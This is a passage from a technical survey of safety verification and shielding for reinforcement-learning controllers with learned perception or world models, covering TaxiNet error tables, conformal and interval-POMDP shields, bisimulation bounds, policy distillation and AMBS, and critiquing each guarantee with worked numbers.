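That approach goes back to Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They divided the aircraft's distance from the centerline into five ranges and its angle into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labeled images and counted its mistakes. These are the results for the angle:

| True direction | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
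|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They then replaced the camera and the network with this table and a similar one for distance. In the resulting model, the aircraft's true state determines the probability of each reading, the reading determines the steering, and the steering determines the next state. Because this model of the whole loop is finite, a model checker can calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

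The first two steps can be worked out by hand. An aircraft starts on the centerline, pointing straight ahead. The tables and the controller's rules give it a 27% chance of turning right by mistake, mostly because TaxiNet often reads "straight" as "left". If it does, it is then right of center and pointing right, with a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which would take it past the 35-degree limit. The chance of failing by this route within two steps is therefore about 1%. The model checker can extend the calculation to 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, however large the perception network is.

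Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check that rejects an image when the network's internal activity matches patterns associated with errors. The system then takes another picture, and it stops after too many rejections in a row. About 82% of the images passed the check, and TaxiNet read the angle correctly in 76% of those, up from 70% without the check. The check also lowered the calculated probability of failure.

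The answer is a probability, and it is valid only if the images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will encounter. With limited data, the error rates are also uncertain. The team calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but only for runs of up to four steps, because the calculations for longer runs exceeded a two-hour limit. They also ignored any misreading that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never read "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.18% at the 95% confidence level.

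Another weakness is that the model draws every reading independently. If 18% of images fail the run-time check, the chance of ten failures in a row under the model is about 4 in 100 million. But a low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next nine too. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by building a separate error table for each environmental condition. This helps only with conditions that someone has listed and collected images for.

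### The conformal shield

A table of errors can tell engineers that a controller is too dangerous, but it does not make the controller safer. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, put a shield between TaxiNet-style perception and the steering. It works in three steps:

1. Before the system runs, a model checker considers each of the 15 combinations of distance and angle as if the aircraft knew its state exactly. It permits an action if the aircraft could then keep its risk of failure over the next few steps below a limit.
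2. Conformal calibration turns the network's single estimate into a set of possible states, which should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
3. While the system runs, the shield allows only the actions that step 1 permits in every state in the set.

Suppose the set contains "far left, pointing left" and "far left, pointing straight". Turning right is safe in both, so the shield allows it. If the set also contains "far left, pointing right", a right turn might take the aircraft past the angle limit. The shield may then have no action to allow, because none is safe in all three states. In practice, the aircraft would stop or hand control to a person, which is easier on a taxiway than in flight.

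Scarbro and colleagues prove a safety bound only for an agent that sees its state perfectly and never gets stuck. If the shield allows a 10% risk at each step, the bound on the risk over 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, which is almost no guarantee. For an agent with a camera, they state the guarantee they would like to have but leave the proof to future work. They collected the calibration images from an unshielded agent. A shielded agent visits different states, so the images it sees may not be exchangeable with the calibration images.

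They tested the shield with 5,500 images from a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. Larger prediction sets led to fewer failures but left the robot stuck more often. At the 95% level it rarely got stuck, and it completed more runs than a robot whose shield relied on the network's single estimate. At 99% and above it completed fewer because it got stuck so often.

### The interval POMDP shield

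The conformal shield uses one image at a time and treats every state in the set as equally important. But earlier images and actions also help narrow down the current state. If the aircraft was far to the left a moment ago, it is unlikely to now be far to the right. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) use this history in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives readings instead of the state itself. It keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and reading. The update requires the rate at which each state produces each reading. Scarbro and Mangal estimate these rates by counting labeled images and put a Clopper-Pearson interval around each estimate, as the robust shield did for transitions. They assume the aircraft's motion is known.

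The error rates are known only to within intervals, so the shield tracks a range of beliefs that includes every belief the data allow. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability β under every belief in that range.

The cart can illustrate the arithmetic, with numbers from a two-state example in the paper. Suppose the cart is at cell 4 and its speed is 1 or 2. Earlier evidence puts the probability of speed 1 between 40% and 60%. The camera now reads "slow", a reading that occurs 70% to 90% of the time at speed 1 and 20% to 40% of the time at speed 2. In the worst case, the new probability of speed 1 is

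(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%.

In the best case it is 87%. Holding speed is safe only at speed 1, so a shield allows it with β = 0.5 but not with β = 0.6. With many states, the exact range of beliefs is too complicated to calculate, so the shield uses linear programming to find a simpler range that contains it. This keeps the guarantee valid but blocks some actions unnecessarily.

This design works better when the controller changes. A shield that steers earlier will change how often the aircraft is far left, without necessarily changing how often the network misreads its position when it is there. A change in the weather, however, can alter those error rates. The intervals account only for the limited number of images, so they narrow as more are added, even if every image was taken on a sunny day.

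The theorem guarantees, at the confidence level chosen for the intervals, that the aircraft stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least (βγ)^H. Here γ is the probability that an action the perfect-perception shield permits keeps the aircraft safe for one more step. In the experiments γ was 1, so with β = 0.95 the guaranteed probability over 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising it to 95% would require a β of about 0.997, and a shield that strict might block nearly every action.

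### How the two shields compare

Scarbro and Mangal first tested their shield with the error counts from the real TaxiNet images. In each run, a controller trained by reinforcement learning steered for 20 steps. At the setting with the fewest failures, 25.5% of runs failed, 21.5% got stuck and 53% finished. A simpler shield that tracks a single belief, and so ignores the uncertainty in the error rates, failed in 35.5% of runs at its own safest setting. An older type of shield that considers only which states are possible, not how probable they are, got stuck in 91% of runs and completed none.

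They also tested an adversarial version, in which an optimizer searched within the intervals for the error rates that would cause the most failures. The interval shield then failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 34.5%.

For a direct comparison with the conformal shield, they used the images from the simulated robot. Each shield has a setting that makes it more or less cautious, so they report both the setting with the fewest failures and the one with the most completed runs:

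| Setting chosen for | Shield | Error rates | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest failures | Conformal | Random | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Fewest failures | Interval POMDP | Random | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Fewest failures | Conformal | Adversarial | 15.5% | 84% | 0.5% |
| Fewest failures | Interval POMDP | Adversarial | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| Most completed | Conformal | Random | 75% | 0% | 25% |
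| Most completed | Interval POMDP | Random | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Most completed | Conformal | Adversarial | 74.5% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Most completed | Interval POMDP | Adversarial | 40% | 37% | 23% |

Which of the two shields is better depends on what happens when the aircraft gets stuck. If it can stop and call a pilot, the cautious conformal shield is the safest option here, though it hardly ever finishes a run. If it has to keep moving, the interval shield is better, because it completes about as many runs as the conformal shield at its best, with roughly half as many failures. The single-belief shield completed the most runs, 38% with random error rates and 41% with adversarial ones, but it failed in 47% and 56% of runs.

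The adversarial figures are probably not the worst possible. The optimizer evaluated each candidate set of error rates on only five runs, and it targeted the interval shield, so the conformal shield was never tested against rates chosen to make it fail. In the tests with real TaxiNet data, the interval shield failed less often under adversarial rates than under random ones at two of the three thresholds for which Scarbro and Mangal give both figures. With β = 0.95, it failed in 27% of runs under adversarial rates and 34% under random ones. The theorem covers the worst case within the intervals, but its 36% guarantee is much weaker than the measured results. The comparison also assumes that conditions do not change between calibration and use, so it does not test the interval shield's main theoretical advantage.

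History helps most when single images are ambiguous. In a simulated pole-balancing task where each reading almost identified the state, every shield that could be run failed in at most 3% of runs, and none got stuck. The full interval method was too slow for that task, which has 82 states. Even on TaxiNet's 16 states, it took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield.

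Those 16 states are 15 combinations of distance and angle, plus one for failure. A real aircraft moves continuously, so two aircraft assigned to the same state can be at different distances from the edge and need different steering. Scarbro and Mangal note that a guarantee for the continuous system would need a separate bound on the error this grouping introduces. They do not derive one, so their theorem applies only to the finite model.

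## Model checking a learned finite model of the environment

The interval shield's theorem does not account for the error from treating a group of states as one. This error matters even more when a neural network chooses the groups. The network can map a continuous environment to a finite set of latent states, which a model checker can then enumerate, but the groups may ignore distinctions that safety depends on. Bisimulation theory defines when grouping states loses nothing and bounds the loss otherwise.

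### When two states count as the same

Two states are bisimilar if the system behaves identically from either one, whatever the controller does. For every action, they must give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. For checking safety properties, they must also carry the same labels, such as "crashed". In a finite model, a program can find the groups by first putting together all states with the same labels and rewards. It then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving into one of the current groups under the same action, and repeats until no group needs splitting.

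For the cart with perfect brakes, the only label is "crashed" and a crash ends the run. The states (4, 3), (5, 2) and (5, 3) are bisimilar because every action in them leads to a crash on the next step. A crash is also unavoidable from (3, 3), but that state belongs in a separate group because braking there delays the crash by a step. If the state also recorded the cart's color, a red cart and a blue one at the same cell and speed would be bisimilar. Merging bisimilar states does not change a model checker's answers.

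Exact bisimulation is too strict for learned models. If the brakes fail 1% of the time in one state and 1.1% in another, the states are not bisimilar, even though the difference hardly matters. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance, which is zero for bisimilar states and small for states that behave almost alike. However, nobody can compute this distance directly for a large continuous environment.

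### The DeepMDP bound

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) showed in *DeepMDP* that two prediction errors are enough to bound it. A DeepMDP consists of an encoder, which maps environment states to latent states, and two models, which predict the reward and the next latent state from the current latent state and action. The reward loss is the average error in the predicted reward. The transition loss is the distance between the predicted distribution of the next latent state and the distribution obtained by encoding the environment's actual next state.

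The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. If a prediction puts 5% of its probability 2 units from where it belongs and the rest in the right place, the distance is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

These losses limit the error in a policy's value, meaning its expected total reward when each step counts γ times as much as the one before. (This discount factor γ has nothing to do with the γ in the interval shield's theorem.) With reward loss L_R and transition loss L_P,

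average error in value ≤ (L_R + γ × K × L_P) / (1 − γ).

K is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the value can change per unit of distance in the latent space. Suppose L_R is 0.01, L_P is 0.02 and K is 2. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.46, which is tolerable if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since they can then add up to 10. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 4.96 out of a possible 100. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for small errors building up from step to step, as in the simulation lemma, an older result about inaccurate models.

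A stronger version uses the largest error in any state instead of the average, and it holds in every state. However, nobody can measure the largest error over states that are missing from the data. The average version needs only the states and actions that one policy visits in the long run, and its conclusion is an average over the same visits. Gelada and colleagues warn in a footnote that the values may be wrong in states the policy rarely visits.

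The bound also needs the value to change smoothly across the latent space. To ensure this, the paper assumes that one step always multiplies the distance between two latent states by less than 1/γ, a condition it calls relatively strong. Safety problems tend to make this condition hard to meet. At cell 4, a cart that holds its speed survives the next step at speed 1 but crashes at speed 2, so K will be large unless the encoder puts those two states far apart.

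Gelada and colleagues wanted better representations for reinforcement learning, and their main practical result was higher scores on Atari games. To make the transition loss easy to compute, they assumed in their experiments that the environment was deterministic.

### Distilling a policy into a finite model

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, turned these bounds into a way to verify a trained policy. Their method, the VAE-MDP, works in five steps:

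1. Train a policy with any deep reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Run the policy and record what happens. From the recording, train an encoder that turns each state into a string of bits, and a model of the transitions between these strings. With 9 to 16 bits there are 512 to 65,536 latent states.
3. During the same training, distil the policy, which means training a second policy to imitate it using only the latent state.
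4. Run the distilled policy in the real environment and estimate the two losses.
5. Compute the distilled policy's probability of failure in the latent model, and use the losses to bound the error when applying the result to the real environment.

Discrete latent states simplify the mathematics. Any two different latent states are at distance 1, so the transition loss becomes the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. The bound on the average error in the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state is then γ × L_P / (1 − γ), with no Lipschitz constant to estimate.

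The bound also requires the encoder to preserve labels, so that a safe state and an unsafe one never share a latent state. Delgrange and colleagues guarantee this by reserving some of the latent state's bits for the labels and copying them in. A person writes the rule for each label, so the network doesn't determine what counts as unsafe. In CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, one label marks a cart position of 1.5 or more and another a pole angle of at least 0.15 radians. But the running system must know the correct labels at every step, and in these tests they came directly from the simulator's variables. A robot with only a camera would need another reliable source of labels.

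To estimate the transition loss, a program subtracts from 1 the probability that the latent model gave to the latent state that actually came next, and averages the result over real steps. The experiments were set to estimate the loss to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, for which the theorem requires ln(4/0.005) / (2 × 0.01²) steps, or about 33,400.

This shortcut overestimates the loss whenever the latent model is uncertain. A model that assigns 50% to heads and 50% to tails is a perfect model of a fair coin, but its estimated loss is 0.5. Grouping states makes the latent model uncertain even in a deterministic environment, because the latent state doesn't include how close the system is to the edge of its group. In most of the 2021 experiments, the estimated transition loss ended up between 0.2 and 0.6.

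Training was also difficult. An encoder that maps everything to the same latent state makes the next latent state trivial to predict, and in one CartPole run the encoder used only two latent states by the end. Preventing this took several extra training terms and a carefully timed schedule.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, trained the model on the losses from the bound instead of a substitute. The new method, the WAE-MDP, avoided the collapse without those extra measures and distilled policies up to ten times faster.

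The WAE-MDP also corrected a flaw in the earlier model, which predicted the bits of the next state independently. Suppose every move from some state leads either to the goal or to an unsafe state, with equal probability. A model with independent bits gives a 25% chance of reaching a state that is both the goal and unsafe, and a 25% chance of reaching one that is neither. The WAE-MDP avoids this by predicting the bits one at a time, each depending on the ones before.

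### From the latent model back to the environment

The 2023 experiments covered five standard simulated control tasks, with between two and eight state variables. The distilled policies earned about as much reward as the originals, and sometimes more. For each task, Delgrange and colleagues picked a distilled policy that balanced reward against model quality and calculated its discounted probability of failure in the latent model, with γ = 0.99. The last column below multiplies the transition loss by γ / (1 − γ), which is 99, to give the error that the bound allows:

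| Task | Failure | Latent states | Transition loss | Failure value in the model | Error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Cart or pole leaves its safe range during the episode | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | Car does not reach its target | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | Two-link arm does not reach its target height | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| LunarLander | Episode ends without a safe landing | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
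| Pendulum | Episode ends outside the safe range of angles | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

A failure value always lies between 0 and 1, so an allowed error of 13 or more puts no limit on it. The verification is correct for the latent model, but the measured losses do not guarantee that it holds for the simulator in any of the five tasks. Delgrange and colleagues wrote in 2021 that losses of 0.2 to 0.6 bound the difference between the two models, but this claim omits the factor γ / (1 − γ) in their theorem.

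The models are probably much more accurate than the bound implies, because the loss estimates are too high. The 2023 experiments also compared the distilled policy's average reward in the simulator with the reward calculated in the latent model. The discounted totals differed by 0.04 in LunarLander and 4.3 in Pendulum. This is useful evidence about typical runs, but two models can give similar average rewards and still give different probabilities of a rare failure.

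Limiting the error to 0.05 with γ = 0.99 would require a transition loss of about 0.0005. The loss would also have to be estimated to within about 0.0005, because an uncertainty of just 0.01 adds 0.99 to the bound. By the same formula, that precision takes about 13 million steps, and possibly more, because the proof treats successive steps as independent samples, while in a real run each state depends heavily on the one before.

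Discounting also makes the failure values hard to interpret. A failure at step 200 counts as 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13, and a failure at step 500 as 0.007. Acrobot's value of 0.002 could mean that the arm hardly ever fails or that it always fails at about step 600.

The theory also assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that every policy settles into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on the starting state. Simulated tasks satisfy this because they restart after every episode. But a physical cart that crashes may stay crashed, and its long-run average would then describe only the crashed state. Without ergodicity, the guarantees cover only sets of states that the system never leaves once it enters them, so they don't cover the cart's drive toward the wall.

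### Rare states and new policies

A latent model with a small average loss can still make a dangerous error. Suppose a deterministic cart crashes once every 1,000 steps, and the model has only two states, "crashed" and "not crashed". From "not crashed", it predicts a 0.1% chance of a crash on the next step. This prediction is off by 0.1 percentage points on the 999 ordinary steps and by 99.9 points on the step that ends in a crash. The average loss is 0.2%, less than a sixtieth of the lowest loss in the table. Yet the model gives the same crash probability to a parked cart and to one at cell 5 and speed 3.

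Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual states. If two states share a latent state, their failure values differ by at most the average bound multiplied by 1/p + 1/q, where p and q are the long-run fractions of time the policy spends in each. For two states that each come up once in 1,000 steps, the multiplier is 2,000. In a continuous environment, a policy normally spends no measurable time in any exact state, so the result gives no bound. The bound is weakest for states close to failure, which matter most for safety, because a good policy rarely visits them.

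The states the policy visits also determine which distinctions the encoder learns. If the distilled policy never drives the cart faster than speed 1, the encoder can put (4, 1) and (4, 2) in the same group without increasing the loss, because (4, 2) never comes up. In the latent model, holding speed at cell 4 is then safe. But if the engineers switch to a faster policy, the cart may reach cell 4 at speed 2, and holding speed there will crash it.

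The measured losses therefore apply only to the distilled policy, not to the original one or to any later version. A shield that blocks some of its actions also creates a new policy, as does a planner that finds a better one in the latent model. After each change, the engineers have to measure the losses again and may have to retrain the encoder. The new policy has to run in the real environment before it has a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on data from those runs. The confidence intervals for learned transitions avoided this problem because they were based on samples of every action in every state, which can be collected only when there are few states.

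### Keeping every possible outcome

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, do not use averages. They ask from which starting states a system under a fixed controller is certain to reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. Their encoder may map states that behave differently to the same latent point, but the latent model must then include every transition that any of those states could make.

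If an encoder records only the cart's cell and the controller always holds the speed, the cart can move from cell 4 to cell 4, 5, 6 or 7, depending on the speed that the encoder left out. A model fitted to the earlier log would reduce these outcomes to a 5% chance of a crash, but Reed and colleagues would keep all four. Two of them are crashes, so a model checker would not certify cell 4. This result is cautious, but it is correct for any mix of cart speeds.

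The method first translates the physical regions into the latent space. For an unsafe region, it samples points, encodes them, draws the smallest convex shape around the results and expands it by a margin that depends on the number of samples. With high confidence, the expanded shape contains every latent state that an unsafe physical state can produce. For the goal, the method underestimates the region instead, keeping only latent states that no reachable state outside the goal can produce.

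Sampling works here because the encoder must be a convex neural network with strictly increasing activation functions and full-rank weight matrices. The boundary of a translated region then comes from the boundary of the original region, and every fiber (the set of states that the encoder maps to the same latent state) is connected. If the dynamics are continuous, the set of possible next latent states is also connected.

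They then learn these sets with a Gaussian process that has an extra, unobserved input for whatever the encoder discarded. Varying this input over its whole range gives the set of predicted outcomes, which they widen by an error margin. They divide the latent space into cells and allow a transition from one cell to another whenever the widened set makes it possible. A model checker then sorts the cells into those that certainly succeed, those that certainly fail and those it cannot decide.

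The theorem is much stronger than the average bounds. If a cell is certain to succeed in the latent model, then every physical state in the domain that the encoder maps to that cell also succeeds in the real system. In the experiments, this guarantee holds with at least 99.99% confidence.

Reed and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems, each of which they reduced to two latent dimensions:

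| Original system | Share of the latent space verified | Time to build the finite model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, no obstacle | 99.999% | 8 minutes |
| 6 variables, no obstacle | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 6 variables, one obstacle | 47% | 70 minutes |
| 26 variables, robot among obstacles | 48% | 104 minutes |

For comparison, verification was also attempted on the unreduced six-variable system. After 51 minutes, the only states confirmed to reach the goal were those already in it.

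The last system has 26 variables, the robot's position and 24 distance readings, which a neural network uses to steer toward a goal. Even a grid with two intervals per variable would have 67 million cells. In one latent cell near an obstacle, some starting states lead to the goal and others to a violation, so the method cannot certify the cell. The 48% is a share of the latent space, so the share of safe physical positions could be quite different.

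This robot is an especially favorable case because, on a fixed map, its position determines all 24 readings, so two numbers are enough to describe it. A machine with more independent variables would require either more latent dimensions, which would enlarge the grid again, or larger fibers, which would leave more cells undecided.

The theorem also has demanding premises. The system must be deterministic and free of noise, and its full state must be observable. The goal and the unsafe regions must be convex, and the engineers must know which states the system can reach in one step from the domain they are checking. They also need a limit on how sharply the dynamics can change and enough data for the Gaussian process to fit accurately. The 99.99% confidence covers only the sampling of the regions. If the engineers estimate the limit on the dynamics from data and miss a sharp change between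 two samples, the theorem no longer applies, but the stated confidence stays the same.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that a convex encoder can represent fewer functions than an ordinary one, and they leave noise and the design of new controllers open. Their method checks only one controller at a time. The controller is part of the dynamics that the Gaussian process learns, so engineers who retrain the controller have to collect new data and repeat the verification.

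## Shields that look ahead in a learned world model

A look-ahead shield checks for safety while the system runs, whereas engineers must repeat the verification by Reed and colleagues for every new controller. At each step, the shield predicts the next few steps under the agent's proposed action and intervenes if they include a violation. It needs a model to make these predictions, but it doesn't need a map of all the safe states, so it can protect a policy that is still learning.

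### From a simulator to a learned model

The most reliable choice is an exact simulator. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) runs a video game forward from its current state and looks for a sequence of actions that stays safe for five steps. The computation required grows exponentially with the look-ahead. With four actions, there are 1,024 sequences of five steps but more than 10¹⁸ sequences of thirty steps. One rule in the game Bowling would need a look-ahead of hundreds of frames.

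If the look-ahead is too short, the shield detects danger too late. A cart at cell 2 and speed 3 can hold its speed without crashing on the next step, so a one-step shield allows that action. The cart is then at cell 5 and speed 3, where every action ends in a crash.

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaced the simulator with a world model that the agent learns from experience, an approach they call latent shielding. Their model is a recurrent state-space model, whose latent state combines a memory with a random part. At each step, a network updates the memory from the previous latent state and action, and an encoder infers the random part from the memory and the new observation. Another network predicts the random part from the memory alone and is trained to match the encoder's output. The model can then predict future states without new observations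 by feeding its own predictions back in. The memory would help with the cart, because its speed can't be read from a single photograph.

He and colleagues add a network that predicts whether a latent state is safe. It learns from labels, because the environment reports after every step whether the agent has broken the specification. The shield then works as follows:

1. It imagines several futures that begin with the proposed action and continue with the agent's own policy, plus a little random noise.
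2. It counts the futures that contain at least one state predicted to be unsafe.
3. If their share is above a threshold, it tries other actions until it finds one with a safe imagined future. If there is none, it picks an action at random.

In a driving task, the shield simulated ten six-step futures and had a threshold of 15%, so two bad futures were enough to block an action.

That task closely resembles the cart. A car has to get as near as possible to the edge of a cliff without going over, and at each step its controls may stick and repeat the previous action. The other task is a grid world, seen as an image, in which the agent collects targets and avoids red squares. These are the average violation counts over five training runs:

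| Task | Shield | Violations in training | Violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | None | 2,306 | 2.25 |
| | Latent | 1,262 | 0.30 |
| | Simulator | 0 | 0 |
| Generated grids | None | 15,309 | 33.7 |
| | Latent | 14,018 | 4.50 |
| | Simulator | 0 | 0 |
| Car, controls stick 10% of the time | None | 90 | 0 |
| | Latent | 58 | 0 |
| | Simulator | 24 | 0 |
| Car, controls stick 50% of the time | None | 158 | 0.54 |
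| | Latent | 92 | 0.18 |
| | Simulator | 80 | 0.22 |

In the grid world, the latent shield prevented most test violations, while the simulator prevented all of them. For the car with the least reliable controls, the difference between 0.18 and 0.22 means little because the standard deviations are about 1. Some of the improvement may not come from the shield, because He et al. also gave the agent a negative reward whenever it broke the specification or the shield intervened, which trains the policy itself to avoid unsafe actions.

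The training violations are partly unavoidable, since the agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like. He et al. also kept the shield off at first and phased it in. An untrained predictor might label every state unsafe, and the shield would then stop the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the predictor.

They acknowledge that the method loses the formal guarantees of earlier shields. The latent shield enforces approximate safety in the learned model, and whether that safety carries over to the environment depends on the model's accuracy. They leave a verifiable version as an open problem.

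### Approximate model-based shielding

Two years later, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) began to supply a theory by bounding the error from sampling a limited number of futures, but only for a model that matches the environment perfectly. Later that year, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) extended the bound to learned models and named the method AMBS.

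AMBS builds on DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent, and trains a separate backup policy to minimize violations. At each step, it simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each with the world model. If at least 99% look safe, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action, without being checked first. The shield therefore checks whether the agent's current policy would stay safe, whereas a classical shield checks whether any controller could.

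Prediction errors build up over a long imagined future, so AMBS uses safety critics to extend its look-ahead to 30 steps. A safety critic is a network that estimates the expected penalty for future violations from the last imagined state onward. AMBS trains two and uses the lower estimate, which avoids needless interventions but makes AMBS more likely to underestimate danger.

AMBS wrongly treats the critic's estimate, which is an average over possible outcomes, as the outcome of a single run. A violation costs 10, and a future counts as safe if its total cost is below about 9.2. Suppose every imagined future ends in a state with a 50% chance of a violation soon afterwards. An accurate critic estimates the expected cost at about 5, so all 512 futures count as safe, and the shield estimates the risk at zero.

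### Sampling error and model error

The theorem behind AMBS concerns the probability that the agent's policy stays safe for the next n steps. The shield's estimate of this probability can be wrong because it simulated too few futures or because the model used to simulate them is inaccurate.

More futures reduce the sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from m independent futures is within ε of the model's true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

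m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.05 with 99% confidence, this gives 1,060 futures. If the futures come from a learned model, the theorem reserves half of the permitted error for the model's own error, so the sampling error has to be half as large. That takes four times as many futures, or 4,239.

With AMBS's settings of 0.09 permitted error and 99% confidence, the formula requires 1,309 futures instead of 512. This shortfall matters little, because the shield only has to avoid underestimating the danger. AMBS is designed to keep the risk over 30 steps below 10%. If the true risk is higher than that and the model is off by at most 4.5 percentage points, the risk in the model is above 5.5%. Fewer than one in a million batches of 512 futures would then pass the 99% test.

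Sampling more imagined futures does not reduce the model's error. If the model has learned that brakes always work, but they fail on a wet track, even a million imagined futures will give a precise but incorrect estimate of the risk.

To limit this error, the theorem requires the model to be close to the real dynamics in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For every state, the divergence between the real and predicted distributions of the next state must be at most ε²/(2n²). The total variation distance between them is then at most ε/(2n). With ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the model's probability for any event on the next step can be off by at most 0.15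 percentage points. Over 30 steps, these errors can add up to as much as 4.5 points.

The 2023 version allowed twice that distance, which is too much for its proof to hold. If a cart has a 0.3% chance of crashing at every step and the model estimates that chance as zero, the model satisfies the 2023 condition. But its estimate of the risk over 30 steps is off by 8.6 percentage points, more than the 4.5 the proof allows.

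Even when the model satisfies the stricter condition, the 10% limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run. The guaranteed chance of getting through a 1,000-step episode without a violation would be only about 3%.

### Whether anyone measures the model error

Neither AMBS paper measures the distance between its world model and the environment. Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition "quite strong" and say it may hold only after the agent has explored the whole state space. They suggest that accuracy in safety-relevant states may be enough. But a careful agent seldom visits those states, and a world model can make confident predictions about situations absent from its training data, a problem known as hallucination.

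In a small environment, engineers could meet the condition by trying every action in each state many times and counting the outcomes. The 2023 paper gives a formula for the number of trials. For a cart whose brakes either work or fail, a distance of 0.15 points would take about 13 million trials of every action in each state.

For larger environments, Goodall and Belardinelli rely on how DreamerV3 learns. Its training reduces the KL divergence between the latent state it predicts and the one it infers after seeing the next image. They prove that the divergence between latent states is an upper bound on the divergence between the underlying physical states, provided the latent state preserves everything relevant in the agent's history. A small enough training loss would therefore satisfy the theorem.

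In practice, models aren't trained to a loss that small. DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), is set to stop reducing the divergence once it falls below 1 nat, the unit of KL divergence. The theorem requires 0.0000045 nats, which is about 220,000 times smaller, so a normal training run provides no evidence that the condition holds. The model could still be accurate, because even a perfect model can have a large loss. If the next image will show the result of a coin toss, the loss is 0.69 nats however good the model is.

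The theorem also assumes that the shield can correctly classify imagined states as safe or unsafe. AMBS relies on a learned cost predictor to classify them, and on the critics for the second half of the look-ahead, so it can make errors that the theorem does not cover.

A better proof could not relax the closeness condition by much. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that methods trained on single steps generally can't do better than error that grows in proportion to the horizon. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves the standard bound as far as possible, but the gain is small when the errors are small. For example, if a model misses a 1% crash risk at every step, adding up the errors over 30 steps gives 30 percentage points, while the exact figure is 26. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective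 Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from changing what the model is trained to do. Heck and colleagues say that their shields could provide provable safety with a learned model only if the model's accuracy were formally guaranteed.

### Results on Atari and Safety Gym

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five Atari games, with 10 million steps of training in each. They compared it with plain DreamerV3 and with a version that has no shield but adds an adjustable penalty for violations. The last column spreads the AMBS total evenly over the whole of training:

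| Game | Violations, plain | Violations, penalty | Violations, AMBS | AMBS average per 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 0.04 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 0.20 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 0.40 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 0.03 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 0.12 |

AMBS had the fewest violations of the three in every game, and it also scored highest in Assault, KungFuMaster and Seaquest. Safety and reward mostly go together in these games, since a player who gets hit usually loses a life. However, each figure comes from a single training run. In Enduro, the Rainbow agent, which has no world model or safety measures, had only 108,000 violations.

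The average of 0.40 in Enduro does not prove that the shield misjudged the risk, although it looks high next to the 10% risk limit. The total includes early training, when the model and the backup policy were still poor, and violations may come in clusters. Neither AMBS paper reports a direct test, which would compare the shield's predicted risks with how often violations followed.

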